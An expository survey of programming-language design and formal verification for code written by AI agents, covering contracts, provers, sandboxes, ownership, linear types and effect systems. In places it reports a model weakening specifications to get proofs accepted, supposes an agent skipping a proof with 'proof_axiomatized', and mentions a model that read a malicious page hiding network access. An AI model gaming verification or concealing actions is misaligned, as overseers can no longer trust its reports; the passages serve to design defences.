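In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026), who created the Python web framework Flask, draws on his experience of programming with agents. He agrees that agents do much better in a language that was common in their training data, but he finds that tools and stability matter too. Swift is well represented in the training data, yet agents struggle with the tools for building Apple applications. Zig is less common and changes quickly, but an agent can manage with the right documentation.

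Most of Ronacher's list concerns local reasoning, the ability to understand a piece of code without looking elsewhere. An agent usually has only a few files in view and finds the rest by searching for text. Explicit types help because they are visible in the file. Many modern languages let programmers omit types and rely on a separate program, the language server, to infer them, but Ronacher finds that agents often don't start it. Go makes programmers put the package name in front of almost every imported name, as in `context.Context`, so a text search finds where the name came from.

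Macros hinder agents because they generate code that doesn't appear in the file. Import aliases, which give an imported function a second name, also hinder them. Agents tend to catch every exception they can and then recover poorly. Indentation that carries meaning, as in Python, makes small edits harder.

Ronacher also wants one command that checks everything and either passes or fails. TypeScript, the version of JavaScript with declared types, falls short because a program can often run even after failing the type check, which misleads the agent. Go does better because its packages can't depend on each other in a circle, which lets the tools easily determine what to retest after a change.

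Much of this list would also help a static analyzer, which likewise works best when it can examine one function at a time. But Ronacher's evidence is his own experience, and he admits that finding out what an agent "wants" is hard. He proposes counting the edits and attempts an agent needs for common tasks.

He used to think the mass of existing code would entrench existing languages, but he now expects more new ones because agents have made libraries easier to replace. When he needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, he had an agent write one, though drivers already existed in Rust, C and Go. He also thinks older languages sacrifice clarity to save typing, which makes little sense if a model does the typing. A new language could start from familiar syntax and change a few things at a time. He has experimented with one such change, having functions declare that they need the clock or the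 database.

### Adding proofs to a general-purpose language

Teams that want proofs don't have to leave their language if its developers add contracts to it. MoonBit, a general-purpose language much younger than Java or Go, did this in version 0.9. Its developers criticize tools that add proofs from outside, such as Frama-C for C and OpenJML for Java, because they read contracts from comments or macros that the language's own editor and build tools don't recognize. Such tools may also lag months or years behind the language. The developers also complain that Dafny and Lean lack libraries and that SPARK ties its users to Ada. In MoonBit, contracts are part of the syntax, and the command `moon prove` checks them.

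The main example is binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. The precondition is that the array is sorted. The postcondition is that if the function returns a position, the value is there, and if it returns nothing, no element equals the value. The writer also has to supply loop invariants. Here, the invariants are that every element before *i* is smaller than the value and every element from *j* onward is larger, where *i* and *j* are the ends of the remaining range. Once the range is empty, these two facts cover the whole array, so the value can't be in it. AI agents wrote much of this proof, including the invariants.

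The announcement recalls a famous fault in Java's binary search, which went unnoticed for almost a decade. Java computed the middle of the range as (*low* + *high*) / 2. In a very large array, the sum can exceed the largest signed 32-bit integer and become negative. MoonBit's prover wouldn't catch this fault because, according to MoonBit's *Formal Verification*, the proofs treat integers as unlimited. MoonBit's example uses a safe formula, *i* + (*j* − *i*) / 2, but the prover would also accept Java's.

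The documentation describes the feature as experimental and lists other limits. Mutable data must stay inside the function that uses it, and the developers recommend a functional style wherever possible. The part of MoonBit that the prover handles best therefore has much in common with Bosque. A writer can also mark a function `proof_axiomatized`, which makes the prover assume its contract instead of proving it. This helps while a proof is unfinished, but an agent told to make `moon prove` succeed could use it to skip the proof. A team would have to search for the marker and approve each use.

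Groovy, a language that runs on the Java virtual machine and can use Java's libraries, uses the add-on approach that MoonBit's developers criticize. *Groovy 6 features for formal method advocates* (King, 2026) explains that Groovy 6 itself checks contracts only at run time. King's experimental add-on, groovy-verify, reads the same contracts and uses Z3 to try to prove them during compilation. If it can't model some of the code, it reports that it skipped the proof, and the run-time check remains.

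One of King's examples transfers money between two people. The precondition requires an amount that isn't negative and doesn't exceed the payer's balance, and the postcondition requires the total to stay the same. The add-on proves the postcondition, and the build fails if someone changes the code to pay the recipient one cent less. In another example, a function sets one account's balance to 100 and a second account's to 200, and the contract requires both accounts to have those balances afterward. The add-on rejects it with a counterexample in which both names refer to the same account. The contract holds once the writer adds the precondition that the accounts are different.

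For the binary search fault, the add-on returns the failing input `mid(1, 2147483647)`. It checks for such overflows only if the writer asks it to.

King's project shows two advantages of starting with a language that people already use. Many Java programs already contain annotations such as `@Positive`, which web applications use to validate input, and groovy-verify treats them as preconditions. groovy-verify also comes with contracts for common parts of the Java library. For example, the method `indexOf` returns −1 if it doesn't find the text, so groovy-verify rejects code that uses the result as a position without checking it. Nobody has proved that Java's library meets these contracts, so they belong to the trusted base. groovy-verify can list the contracts that each proof relied on.

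The same language also makes some faults hard to see. King describes a counter that should never exceed 1. The code checks whether the counter is below 1 and, if so, adds 1. If two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) both check before either adds, the counter reaches 2. This happened about 5 times in 7 billion test runs. The add-on proves the limit for the faulty version as well as for a version with a lock, because its proof assumes that threads don't interfere with each other. King uses other tools to look for such faults. Bosque avoids them because its values can't change.

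### Translating ordinary code for a prover

A team can also leave its Python code as it is and prove a translation of it correct. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) uses a model to translate the code into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification system. Other projects also translate C, Java and Ada programs into WhyML to verify them.

The model first adds types to the Python function. It then rewrites the function in WhyML and adds contracts, and Why3 passes the resulting formulas to an automatic prover. If the prover or Why3 reports an error, the model receives the message along with all its earlier attempts, and tries again up to ten times.

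Danial and Khan tested the system on ten Python functions with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Functions with only `if` and `else` needed 1.5 attempts on average, those with `for` loops 4, and those with `while` loops 5.5. The system failed only on `bubble_sort`, a simple sorting method, where the prover ran out of time after the tenth attempt. About half of the errors came from not knowing Why3's libraries and about 30% from its syntax. Documentation or more training could reduce both kinds of error.

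More seriously, nothing checks whether the WhyML program does the same thing as the Python program. On its tenth attempt at `sum_array`, the model replaced the loop with a recursive function. The prover accepted it, but the proof does not cover the Python loop that a user would run. In `binary_search`, the model first mistranslated Python's decimal numbers and eventually used integers instead. Danial and Khan also found that the model switched to the simplest specification when a postcondition was hard to prove. A success therefore shows only that a WhyML program written by the model meets contracts written by the same model.

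MoonBit also translates its programs into Why3's language, but it uses an ordinary compiler to do so. A fault in that compiler could affect every proof, though its developers can find it once and fix it for everybody. When a model does the translation, somebody has to compare the original program with the translated one each time.

### Proving ordinary C

Another reply to Manheim's question in 2019 went further than any of these proposals. The commenter argued that people could prove C programs correct without limiting themselves to a safe part of the language. They would have to prove that each potentially dangerous action, such as reading memory through a pointer (a stored memory address), makes sense. For example, someone proving that a list is still sorted after an operation would also have to prove that its pointers still connect the items correctly, which a safer language would not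 require. The commenter expected mature tools to handle 99% of these extra proofs. The rest would be small next to the work of proving that the program does what it is meant to do, so using a safer language would save little effort.

The commenter conceded that OCaml was more popular than C for proven code because a safer language makes proofs simpler. They also conceded that some of the necessary tools didn't exist yet, because proof systems worked well on mathematical functions but poorly on much of what ordinary software does.

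VeriFast, a checker for C, Java and Rust, shows what the extra proofs involve. It uses separation logic, which describes memory piece by piece and records which pieces a function owns. In one example, a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a linked list, where each item holds the address of the next, needs 34 lines of supporting annotations. Many of them mark where the checker should replace the phrase "a list starting here" with its definition, an item followed by a shorter list, and where it should reverse the replacement. Others prove that two stretches of list joined together form a list. The annotations establish only that the function starts with a well-formed list and returns one, so a function that returned the list without adding anything would satisfy the same contract.

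Fan and colleagues measured how well models write such annotations. They took 303 functions from 60 small C programs and described the intended behavior of each at three levels of detail, from plain English to nearly complete contracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each had one attempt at every version. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. The rate was 51% for functions with simple uses of memory, about 12% for those with concurrency and 11% for those with loops.

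The researchers then repaired 354 of the failed results by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were errors of logic. In 52% of cases, VeriFast needed a fact about a piece of memory that the annotations didn't supply. The models mostly got the program's logic right and failed at the pointer bookkeeping, which the 2019 commenter expected tools to take over. VeriFast has an automatic mode for some of this work, which the researchers found would fix 39% of the errors that involved expanding or restoring definitions, well below the commenter's 99%.

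These results weaken the "rounding error" argument as a description of tools in 2026, but they don't refute it. The functions were short, and many of their contracts were mainly about memory, so memory errors were bound to be common. In a large payroll system, the tax rules might need far more proof than the pointers. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't correct their work after seeing VeriFast's messages. The study also didn't test a safer language for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the failed functions would have passed in one.

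### Confining the running program

A sandbox runs a program inside a boundary and blocks any request that the rules don't allow. It doesn't depend on proofs or on the language the program is written in. Browser makers rely on sandboxes because browsers run code from websites that users have no reason to trust. The Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and developers, builds similar tools for servers around WebAssembly, a compact format into which compilers can translate C, Rust, Go and other languages. A WebAssembly program has no direct access to files or the network. It can call only the functions that its host provides, and the host can stop it after a fixed number of steps.

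The case for limits outside the language is strong where there is a lot of existing code. A sandbox works on a 20-year-old C library even if nobody ever wrote a contract for it. The model needs no training in a new language, and it can't weaken the rules as long as they are stored where it can't edit them. Rice's theorem is no obstacle either, because the sandbox can block a program when it tries to open a file, without having to predict whether it will.

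A sandbox for `settle`, the payment function in the first section, could allow access to the log file and nothing else. If a faulty version retried a failed payment forever, the host would stop it. But the sandbox would not block a payment of −50 cents, which takes money from the payee, because the program would only be changing its own memory and writing an ordinary line to the log. A sandbox controls which resources a program uses but doesn't check whether it uses them correctly. Stopping a program can also do damage. If the host stops `settle` after it has debited the payer but before it has credited the payee, and the balances persist, the money is in neither account.

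A sandbox also usually surrounds a whole program, so if one part needs the network, a date-formatting library in the same program can often use it too. Aver and AILANG can distinguish the two parts because each function declares its effects. WebAssembly can restrict parts of a program separately, but somebody has to split the program up and decide what each part may call.

One participant in the 2019 discussion rejected relying on limits to what a program can do. In this participant's view, people would ideally prove that the program won't do anything harmful, and a proof of correctness would be enough. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than a sandbox if the specification covers every harm that matters. A sandbox requires less foresight, because a rule against network access also blocks uses of the network that nobody thought of.

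### Where the views part

Few of these people would object to combining several methods. Their disagreement about which guarantees the language itself should provide comes down to five points.

1. Mutation. Bosque removes it, MoonBit's prover wants it kept inside a function, and the 2019 commenter would allow it everywhere and prove each use safe. The choice depends on how much proof work changeable memory adds and how much of that work tools can take over.
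2. Side effects. The new languages mostly make each function declare them, while a sandbox controls them at the edge of the program. A declaration is worth the trouble if it prevents harm that the outer boundary would let through.
3. Resource bounds. A host can stop any program that uses too much time or memory. Proving a limit in advance would avoid a sudden stop, but it may require giving up some kinds of loops and recursion.
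4. Contracts. Everybody except the supporters of a sandbox depends on them, so somebody has to make sure that they express what the person wanted.
5. The cost to the writer. Supporters of existing languages expect models to do best with what they know and with libraries that already work. Supporters of new languages expect a model to learn the rules from a guide and a strict compiler, and to write the missing libraries itself.

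## Does restricting mutation make code easier to verify?

A proof about a program relies on facts proved at earlier lines, and after every mutation the checker has to determine which of them still hold. Restricting mutation reduces this work, and researchers have measured the reduction on real systems.

### What a call leaves unchanged

Suppose account *a* holds 100, *b* holds 20 and *c* holds 50, and a program transfers 30 from *a* to *b*. The postcondition is that *a* falls to 70 and *b* rises to 50. It doesn't mention *c*, so a faulty transfer that also emptied *c* would satisfy it. A checker relying on this postcondition can't assume that *c* still holds 50 after the call. The writer could add that *c* is unchanged, but a large program may contain thousands of other objects that the transfer doesn't touch. The difficulty of specifying what stays the same without listing it all is called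 the frame problem.

Aliasing is a second difficulty. If *a* and *b* are two names for the same account, the program subtracts 30 from 100 and adds 30 back. The balance ends at 100, so the postcondition that *a* falls to 70 is false.

In Dafny, where objects are shared and mutable, the writer has to deal with both difficulties:

```dafny
class Account { var balance: int }

method Transfer(a: Account, b: Account, amount: int)
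  requires a != b
  requires 0 < amount <= a.balance
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) - amount
  ensures b.balance == old(b.balance) + amount
{
  a.balance := a.balance - amount;
  b.balance := b.balance + amount;
}
```

The `modifies` line allows the method to change these two objects and no other existing ones. Without the line `a != b`, Dafny rejects the method, because the postconditions fail when the accounts are the same. That line requires every caller to prove that the accounts differ. A caller that uses the fact about *c* must also prove that *c* is neither *a* nor *b*.

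*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance et al., 2023) gives the general rule that a change made through one name cannot invalidate a fact about the data reachable from another if the two names lead to entirely separate memory. Showing that the memory is separate gets harder as programs grow. Three names can refer to the same or different objects in five ways, and ten names can do so in 115,975 ways.

If accounts are immutable values, the transfer returns two new accounts, holding 70 and 50. It can't change *a*, *b* or *c*, so every earlier fact about them remains true.

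### Five remedies, from loose to strict

**Frame clauses**, such as Dafny's `modifies`, restrict the programmer least. Functions that appear in contracts have a matching `reads` clause, which lists the objects their result depends on, so the checker can rule out any effect from changes to other objects. For a linked structure, the programmer usually maintains a set of all the objects in it and proves that the sets of different structures don't overlap. Dafny removes this set before the program runs. The programmer can still build any structure but has to write these extra proofs, and a gap in them can be hard to find. *Linear Types for Large-Scale Systems Verification* (Li, Lattuada and colleagues, 2022) describes a container that stored its data in a tree. The proof omitted the fact that the container wasn't part of the tree, and Dafny reported that the container had the wrong contents after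 an insertion, which looked like a fault in the insertion code.

**Separation logic** makes separateness part of the notation. The formula `a ↦ 100 ∗ b ↦ 20` describes two separate pieces of memory, one at *a* holding 100 and one at *b* holding 20, so it can't be true if *a* and *b* are the same account. The frame problem then has a short answer, the frame rule:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

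Here {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds when it ends. R describes any separate memory, for example `c ↦ 50`. C must also not assign to a variable that appears in R. The balance of *c* is therefore still 50 after the transfer, even though *c* doesn't appear in the transfer's contract.

Separation logic can describe almost any structure, including ones with pointers in both directions, but verification with it is less automated. SMT solvers support it poorly, so tools depend on heuristics or annotations. VeriFast, for example, needed 34 lines of annotations for a 16-line function. In a thesis on verifying concurrent software, Hance cites this manual effort as one reason systems with thousands of lines remain hard to verify.

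**Ownership and borrowing** prevent harmful aliasing before any proof begins. In Rust, each value has one owner, which can lend references to it. At any time there may be either one reference that can change the value or any number that can only read it. The call `transfer(&mut x, &mut x, 30)` doesn't compile, so the contract doesn't need to require `a != b`. SPARK had no pointers for most of its history and now allows them under similar rules. The writer gives up structures in which several parts hold references that can change the same item.

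**Linear types** require a program to use each linear value exactly once, so the program cannot copy the value or silently drop it. Li and colleagues added them to Dafny to create Linear Dafny. A Linear Dafny method that updates a linear list takes the old list and returns a new one. The compiled program changes the list in place, which is safe because nothing else can refer to the old version, but the solver treats the two versions as separate values that never change.

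Linear Dafny lets a program lend out a value for reading, but its rules are stricter than Rust's. For example, a data structure can't store a borrowed reference. To work around these limits, the researchers had to add methods to their cache that only pass requests along. They estimate that borrowing rules as flexible as Rust's would shorten the cache module by 242 lines, or 55%.

**Full immutability** makes aliasing harmless but rules out in-place updates. Changing one element of an ordinary Dafny sequence copies the whole sequence, although many functional languages copy less by letting the old and new versions share their unchanged parts.

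Immutability doesn't prevent every mistake with a repeated account. If a caller passes the same account to the transfer twice, it gets back one version with 70 and another with 130. Both postconditions hold, but if the caller saves the version with 130, the account's balance has wrongly increased by 30. Linear types would reject this call because it uses the account twice.

None of these rules helps if a program refers to accounts by number, because in any language the sender and receiver of a payment can have the same number. *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in Move, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. Move controls references much as Rust does, but the example identifies accounts by address, so it still has to check that the sender and receiver differ.

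### What a loop leaves unchanged

A loop raises the frame problem again. To cover every pass at once, the checker discards what it had established about the data that the loop changes and keeps only the loop's invariant. This Dafny method adds one cent to every balance in an array:

```dafny
method AddCent(xs: array<int>)
  modifies xs
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < xs.Length ==> xs[k] == old(xs[k]) + 1
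{
  var i := 0;
  while i < xs.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= xs.Length
    // balances already updated
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] == old(xs[k]) + 1
    // balances not reached yet
    invariant forall k :: i <= k < xs.Length ==> xs[k] == old(xs[k])
  {
    xs[i] := xs[i] + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The proof would fail without the line stating that the loop hasn't changed the later balances, even though that seems obvious. Without it, the checker can't establish that a balance still has its original value when the loop reaches it.

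Other loops need facts that a solver can't find by itself. Lattuada and colleagues verify a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. To show that no sum exceeds the largest 64-bit integer, the proof uses the fact that the sequence never decreases. Proving that fact requires induction, which Z3 can't do automatically, so the programmer writes the proof as a separate recursive function.

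A fixed operation such as `map` avoids most of this work. The tool's designers establish once that item *k* of the result is the given function applied to item *k* of the input, and every program that uses `map` can rely on this. This is why Bosque has no loops. Without loops, the writer gives up direct control over the order of steps. Binary search, for example, doesn't fit `map` or `filter`, so the writer needs recursion or a ready-made search operation.

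### One storage system with and without linear types

Li and colleagues have most directly measured what controlling aliasing saves. They started with VeriBetrKV, a storage system that some of them had helped build and verify in ordinary Dafny. It keeps data in a tree on disk and must recover correctly after a crash. They converted the part that contains the running code, about 24,000 lines of code and proof, to Linear Dafny. The new version used linear types for 91% of this part and frame clauses for the remaining 9%.

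The linear version needed 28% fewer lines of proof and 30% less total checking time. The ratio of proof to executable code fell from 5:1 to 3.5:1. The researchers attribute about nine-tenths of the reduction in proof to the conversion and the rest to other improvements they made.

To cope with mutable memory, the original developers split code into tiny methods under a half-joking "rule of three semicolons", which allowed at most three statements that changed memory per method. They also wrote many components twice, once as a model without mutation and once as the real code, so that a failed proof about the real code could only be about memory or a mismatch with the model. Proof text fell by 56% where linear types let the researchers delete the model, and by 18% where they converted the code but kept the model. They deleted models for only 27% of the code, because deleting the others would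 have meant restructuring the proofs. A system that used linear types from the start might therefore reduce proof text by more than the 28% achieved overall.

Of the 353 methods measured, 284 took less than five seconds to check in ordinary Dafny, and linear types made no significant difference to them. Among the 69 slower methods, the median checking time fell by about half with linear types, but eight of them became slower, some because they now included proofs that had been separate.

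Error messages improved too. If a program released data after handing it to the cache, the type checker pointed to the exact line within seconds. In the original, a missing fact about memory could leave the solver running for over a minute without an answer.

This evidence comes from one system, converted by researchers who were also testing their own language. But they compared two versions of the same program, while most other comparisons change much more than how memory is handled.

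### How much of Verus's speed comes from ownership?

Verus assumes that the results of Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces ownership, are correct. It translates a read-only reference into a plain value, and a reference that can change a value into two constants, for the value before and after the call, so the formula to be proved needs no description of memory. This makes the borrow checker part of the trusted base, and a bug in it could lead Verus to accept a false proof.

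Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024), in *Verus*, compared the tool with four others on linked lists. Creusot and Prusti also verify Rust, while Dafny and Low★, a language for verified low-level code, have to reason about memory explicitly. The times are in seconds:

| Tool | List with links in one direction | List with links in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| Creusot | 1.88 (incomplete proof) | 30.83 |
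| Dafny | 3.83 | 28.11 |
| Low★ | 7.16 | 70.17 |
| Prusti | 18.80 | Can't express it |

A more direct test of aliasing used a function that added items to four lists in turn and then asserted simple facts about them, so each tool had to prove that changing one list didn't affect the others. Dafny's checking time grew steeply with the number of additions, and Low★ returned no result when there was more than one addition. Creusot and Prusti did better, though their times still grew faster than the number of additions. Verus needed about 1.6 milliseconds more for each addition.

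The test suggests that ownership helps as the number of changes grows, but ownership doesn't explain all of Verus's speed. Prusti, which also builds on Rust's ownership, took almost five times as long as Dafny on the simpler list. The researchers credit much of the difference to the small formulas that Verus sends to the solver. Verus leaves out definitions that the proof doesn't need and applies general statements to particular cases sparingly.

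Verus also reduced checking time for larger systems. The team translated part of IronKV, a system that stores data across several machines, from Dafny to Verus. On one processor core, checking time fell from 445 to 41 seconds, and the proof shrank from 8,070 to 4,509 lines. They also translated a library that lets many threads share a data structure, and its checking time fell from 1,089 to 17 seconds. The original library was written in Linear Dafny, so it already had linear types. Most of that gain must have come from other improvements, and the researchers attribute the shorter proof mainly to a new way of describing how threads share data. Li and colleagues' 30% is therefore a better estimate of the time saved by controlling aliasing than Verus's much larger speedups.

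### Removing references from Move programs

The Move Prover goes a step further and rewrites a program so that it contains no references at all. A function that changes a number through a reference becomes one that returns a new number:

```
fun increment(x: &mut u64) { *x = *x + 1 }     // before
fun increment(x: u64): u64 { x + 1 }           // after
```

The caller then stores the result where the old number was. This is safe because no other part of the program can read a value while a mutable reference to it exists. When the program decides only at run time which of two accounts a reference points to, the prover attaches a label recording where the value came from and uses the label to put the new value back in the right place. Dill and colleagues say that such cases are rare in practice. Move helps by preventing programs from storing references in the blockchain's permanent data.

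The developers used the prover on the Diem blockchain, which had about 8,800 lines of Move and 6,500 lines of specifications, including comments. The prover checked this code automatically in a few minutes, and every change had to pass the check before entering the codebase. An earlier version often timed out, especially on programs with errors, and when it did, developers got no failing example to learn from. Verifying the largest module originally took 9.9 seconds with some of its most complex functions excluded. It later took 7.3 seconds for every function, even with three times as many global invariants and about 50% more conditions on functions.

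Dill and colleagues call the removal of references one of the most important reasons for this improvement, but they didn't measure its effect separately. They made two other major changes at about the same time: checking each invariant right after any instruction that could break it, and giving the solver a separate version of general-purpose code for each type of data. They credit the second change most for ending the timeouts. Blockchain programs are also small and mostly run one step at a time, which makes them easier to verify than most software. *Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (2026) continues work on the prover by addressing functions that a program handles as values.

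### The same task with loops and with recursion

*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) tested whether a program's structure affects how easily a tool can verify it. For each of 73 programming exercises about whole numbers and sequences, OpenAI models wrote four programs in WhyML, Why3's language. Two stored the data in arrays and two in linked lists, and in each pair one used recursion and the other used loops and mutable variables. The researchers fixed the contracts before the models wrote the code. All 292 programs passed their tests, and GPT-5.5 then added the annotations for the proofs, with two chances to repair a failure.

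Why3 verified 96 programs at the first attempt and 154 after the repairs. The choice between recursion and loops mattered more than the choice of data structure:

| Feature of the program | Verified, out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Recursion | 84 |
| Loops and mutable variables | 70 |
| Arrays | 79 |
| Linked lists | 75 |

The gap between recursion and loops was wider at the first attempt, when 58 recursive programs were verified, compared with 38 that used loops. The repairs helped the loops more, often by supplying missing invariants. Of the 138 programs that remained unverified, 62 had only one unproved goal left. In one program, the missing fact was simply that if a stretch of numbers alternates between rising and falling, it still does so without its last number.

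Yu and Martins attribute recursion's advantage to the form of the contracts. Many contracts defined the correct answer recursively, so a recursive program could follow the definition step by step, while a loop needed an invariant that covered everything it had processed so far. Contracts in a different style might have reduced the gap. With only 14 programs between the two groups, chance could also account for part of it. The study doesn't measure the effect of aliasing, because a program can have mutable variables without having two names for the same one.

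For 25 exercises, some of the four programs passed verification and others failed. At least one program passed for 49 exercises, while array programs with recursion, the most successful single kind, passed for 44. Allowing loops as well as recursion is therefore somewhat useful when a model can write both with little extra compute.

### Is language safety a minor gain?

The LessWrong commenter who wanted to prove ordinary C programs correct thought that a safer language would save little, because most of the effort goes into proving that a program does what it should. The storage system partly supports this, since it still needed 72% as much proof after the conversion. But the savings of 28% overall, and 56% where the duplicate models could be removed, are not negligible.

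The saving compared with C would probably be larger. Ordinary Dafny already prevents a program from using memory it has released, so the study measured only the benefit of controlling aliasing. But a storage system consists largely of trees, caches and queues that change constantly. A payroll program with complicated tax rules and simple data would probably gain less, though none of these studies covers one.

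The commenter also expected better tools to take over nearly all of the memory proofs. Verus shows that designing the solver's formulas better can save a lot of time. But in Li and colleagues' study, a type checker took over the memory proofs, and it could do this only because the language restricted copying.

### Structures that need sharing

Some useful data structures don't fit these rules. In a doubly linked list, each item points to the next and previous items, so two neighbors point to the same item and neither can be its only owner. Graphs, shared caches and queues that several threads use raise similar problems.

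Rust programmers can write such code in a block marked `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. Memory safety is then guaranteed only if the programmer has followed the rules in every such block. A mistake in one block can corrupt data that ordinary code elsewhere relies on. For example, the unsafe function `get_unchecked` reads an item from a list without checking that the position exists. Rust leaves that check to the programmer, but Verus can give such a function the precondition that the position lies within the list, which the caller then has to prove.

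Verus separates a pointer's address from the permission to use it. A program can copy the address freely, but it must hold the permission to read or write there. The permission exists only in the proof and follows the ownership rules, so it can't be duplicated. Releasing the memory uses up the permission, so any later read from the address fails the check. A doubly linked list keeps one permission for each item in a single table, so its ownership has no loops even though its pointers do.

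Sharing can also limit what a proof can establish. Suppose several parts of a program share a stored result, and the first part that needs it computes and saves it. Verus can handle this with a cell whose contents must always satisfy a stated condition, here that the cell is either empty or holds the correct answer. Any answer read from the cell is then known to be correct. But if the cell held a running total and the condition were only that the total is never negative, a proof about code that reads the cell couldn't establish what the total was.

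Linear Dafny falls back on frame clauses where linear types don't fit, as in 9% of the storage system's code. That code needs more proof, but the solver still checks it, so the guarantee is the same. Verus also avoids a gap in the checking by rejecting any unsafe feature it can't verify. Its proofs still assume that its basic pointer operations behave as described, so those operations are part of the trusted base.

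Even with these tools, low-level code can require long proofs. A verified page table, the structure an operating system uses to translate memory addresses, needed 5,329 lines of proof for 400 lines of code. That is about 13 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 3 in the Verus version of IronKV. Shared memory is only one of the difficulties. The page table also packs addresses and settings into single 64-bit numbers, so the proof has to account for individual bits.

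A team using ordinary Rust can make the compiler reject `unsafe` in the code its models write. This setting doesn't cover the libraries the code calls, and many of those, including Rust's standard library, contain unsafe code.

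## Does declaring side effects limit what AI-written code can do?

If Python required `settle`, the payment function from the first section, to declare that it writes to a log, a tester could use the declaration to replace the real file with a temporary list. A security reviewer could refuse to run any version of `settle` that declares network access. The same notation can serve both people, but the reviewer needs much stricter rules. The tester can assume that the code's writer wants the declaration to be accurate, while the reviewer has to assume that the writer, perhaps a model that has just read a malicious web page, would hide the network access if it could.

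### How a compiler infers effects

Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, describes a language from Microsoft Research in which every function's type includes its effects. Programmers don't have to write them, because the compiler starts from built-in operations with known effects and follows the calls. Here is an example in a similar notation, with an effect called `log`:

```
function fee(amount)    { amount / 50 }                              // no effects
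function charge(amount) { write_log(amount); amount + fee(amount) }  // log
function bill(amounts)  { map(amounts, charge) }                     // log
```

`fee` only does arithmetic. `charge` calls `write_log`, so it has the effect `log`. `bill` doesn't call `write_log` directly, but it also has the effect `log` because it passes `charge` to `map`, which applies it to every amount. If someone later adds a network call to `fee`, the compiler adds a network effect to all three functions.

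The effects of `map` depend on the function it receives. Without a way to express this, a language would need one `map` for pure functions, another for functions that write to a log, and so on. Koka gives `map` this type:

map : (list⟨α⟩, α → μ β) → μ list⟨β⟩

α and β stand for any types of data and μ for any effects, so `map` has the same effects as the function passed to it. This is called effect polymorphism, and it lets programmers write a general-purpose function once and use it with any effects.

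A function can also handle an effect of the code it calls, so that the effect doesn't appear in the function's own type. Koka's `catch` runs code that may throw an exception and passes any exception to a second function. The whole expression then has no exception effect, unless the second function can also throw an exception.

An effect in a function's type means only that the function may cause it. *Modular probabilistic programming with algebraic effects* (2019) notes that no compiler can work out in every case exactly which effects will occur. The absence of an effect, however, is a guarantee. Leijen proves, for example, that code whose type lacks the exception effect never throws an uncaught exception.

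### A fake clock for a test

Ronacher gives an example of how declared effects help with testing. His function issues a login token that expires after 24 hours:

```
fn issue(sub: UserId, scopes: []Scope) -> Token
    needs { time, rng }
```

The second line declares that the function needs the current time and a source of random numbers. His test sets the clock to 11 p.m. on 6 February 2026, gives the random generator a fixed starting value, and checks that the token expires in the future. Because the clock stays fixed, a stricter test could check that the token expires at exactly 11 p.m. the next day. The compiler's error messages show what the test must supply, so a model writing it doesn't have to search `issue` and everything it calls for hidden uses of the clock.

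Koka and similar languages provide effect handlers for this purpose. When a function requests the time, it pauses until the nearest enclosing handler for that effect supplies a value. In normal use, the handler reads the real clock, while in a test it returns a constant. A network handler could return a saved web page or simulate a failed connection, so tests can cover rare failures.

Declarations can be tedious to maintain, because when a function deep in a program starts using the clock, the declarations of all its callers must change too. Ronacher has experimented with treating a missing declaration as a warning rather than an error, and having the code formatter add it to the function and its callers.

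### Turning the record into a limit

The formatter suits the tester but not the security reviewer. If a model adds a network call to `issue`, the formatter adds the network to the list and the code passes. The list accurately records what the code may do but doesn't restrict it. The same is true of effects that a compiler infers. To impose a limit, somebody has to fix the permitted effects somewhere in the program, make the compiler reject any others, and prevent the model from editing the list. A team could let the formatter update lists freely inside a module and freeze the lists on functions that other modules call.

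Some languages make such limits easier to express than others. Leijen acknowledges that a Koka programmer can forbid an effect only by listing all the effects that are allowed, which makes code harder to reuse. Links, a language for web applications, makes the absence of an effect explicit in the type, according to *A monadic interpreter and type-and-effect checker* (2026). A programmer can then forbid network access without restricting other effects.

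Flix, another language with effects in its types, lets a team set limits for each outside library it uses. At the `paranoid` level, a library can't use the general input-output effect `IO`, call Java code or use unchecked casts, which override the type checker. The default level, `plain`, permits `IO` but forbids the other two. The `unrestricted` level permits all three. A library at the default level can therefore read files, but its types must show the `IO` effect.

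### Capabilities that cannot leave their scope

An effect such as "writes files" usually covers every file. A capability can be narrower and cover a single file, folder or server.

Mog, a small language for programs that AI agents write and then load into themselves, is based on capabilities. In *Show HN*, belisarius222 explains that a Mog program can call only the functions its host supplies, and the host can inspect every request. Several commenters asked why this needed a new language, since existing tools such as Deno, which runs JavaScript with restricted permissions, already offer similar restrictions. Mog's creator said WebAssembly was probably the closest existing system and conceded that Mog would not yet beat established systems at much. Another commenter pointed out that Mog doesn't track where data came from, so a program that is allowed to read email and post to a website can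 publish somebody's email.

Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that tracks which capabilities each value holds. A function that takes text and writes it to a file called `out` has the type `String ->{out} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The braces contain the capture set, which lists the capabilities the function may use. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set, so it is pure.

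Capture sets also stop code from keeping a capability for too long. The function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder, passes it to a block of code and cancels it when the block ends. The following program tries to keep it:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/reports"): folder =>
  () => folder.access("june.txt").read()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file only when called later. That function's type must include `folder` in its capture set, but the result of `requestFileSystem` must have a type that is valid outside the block, where `folder` doesn't exist. No type meets both requirements, so the compiler rejects the program. It would also reject an attempt to store `folder` in a list or variable outside the block.

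### Agents that write Scala instead of calling tools

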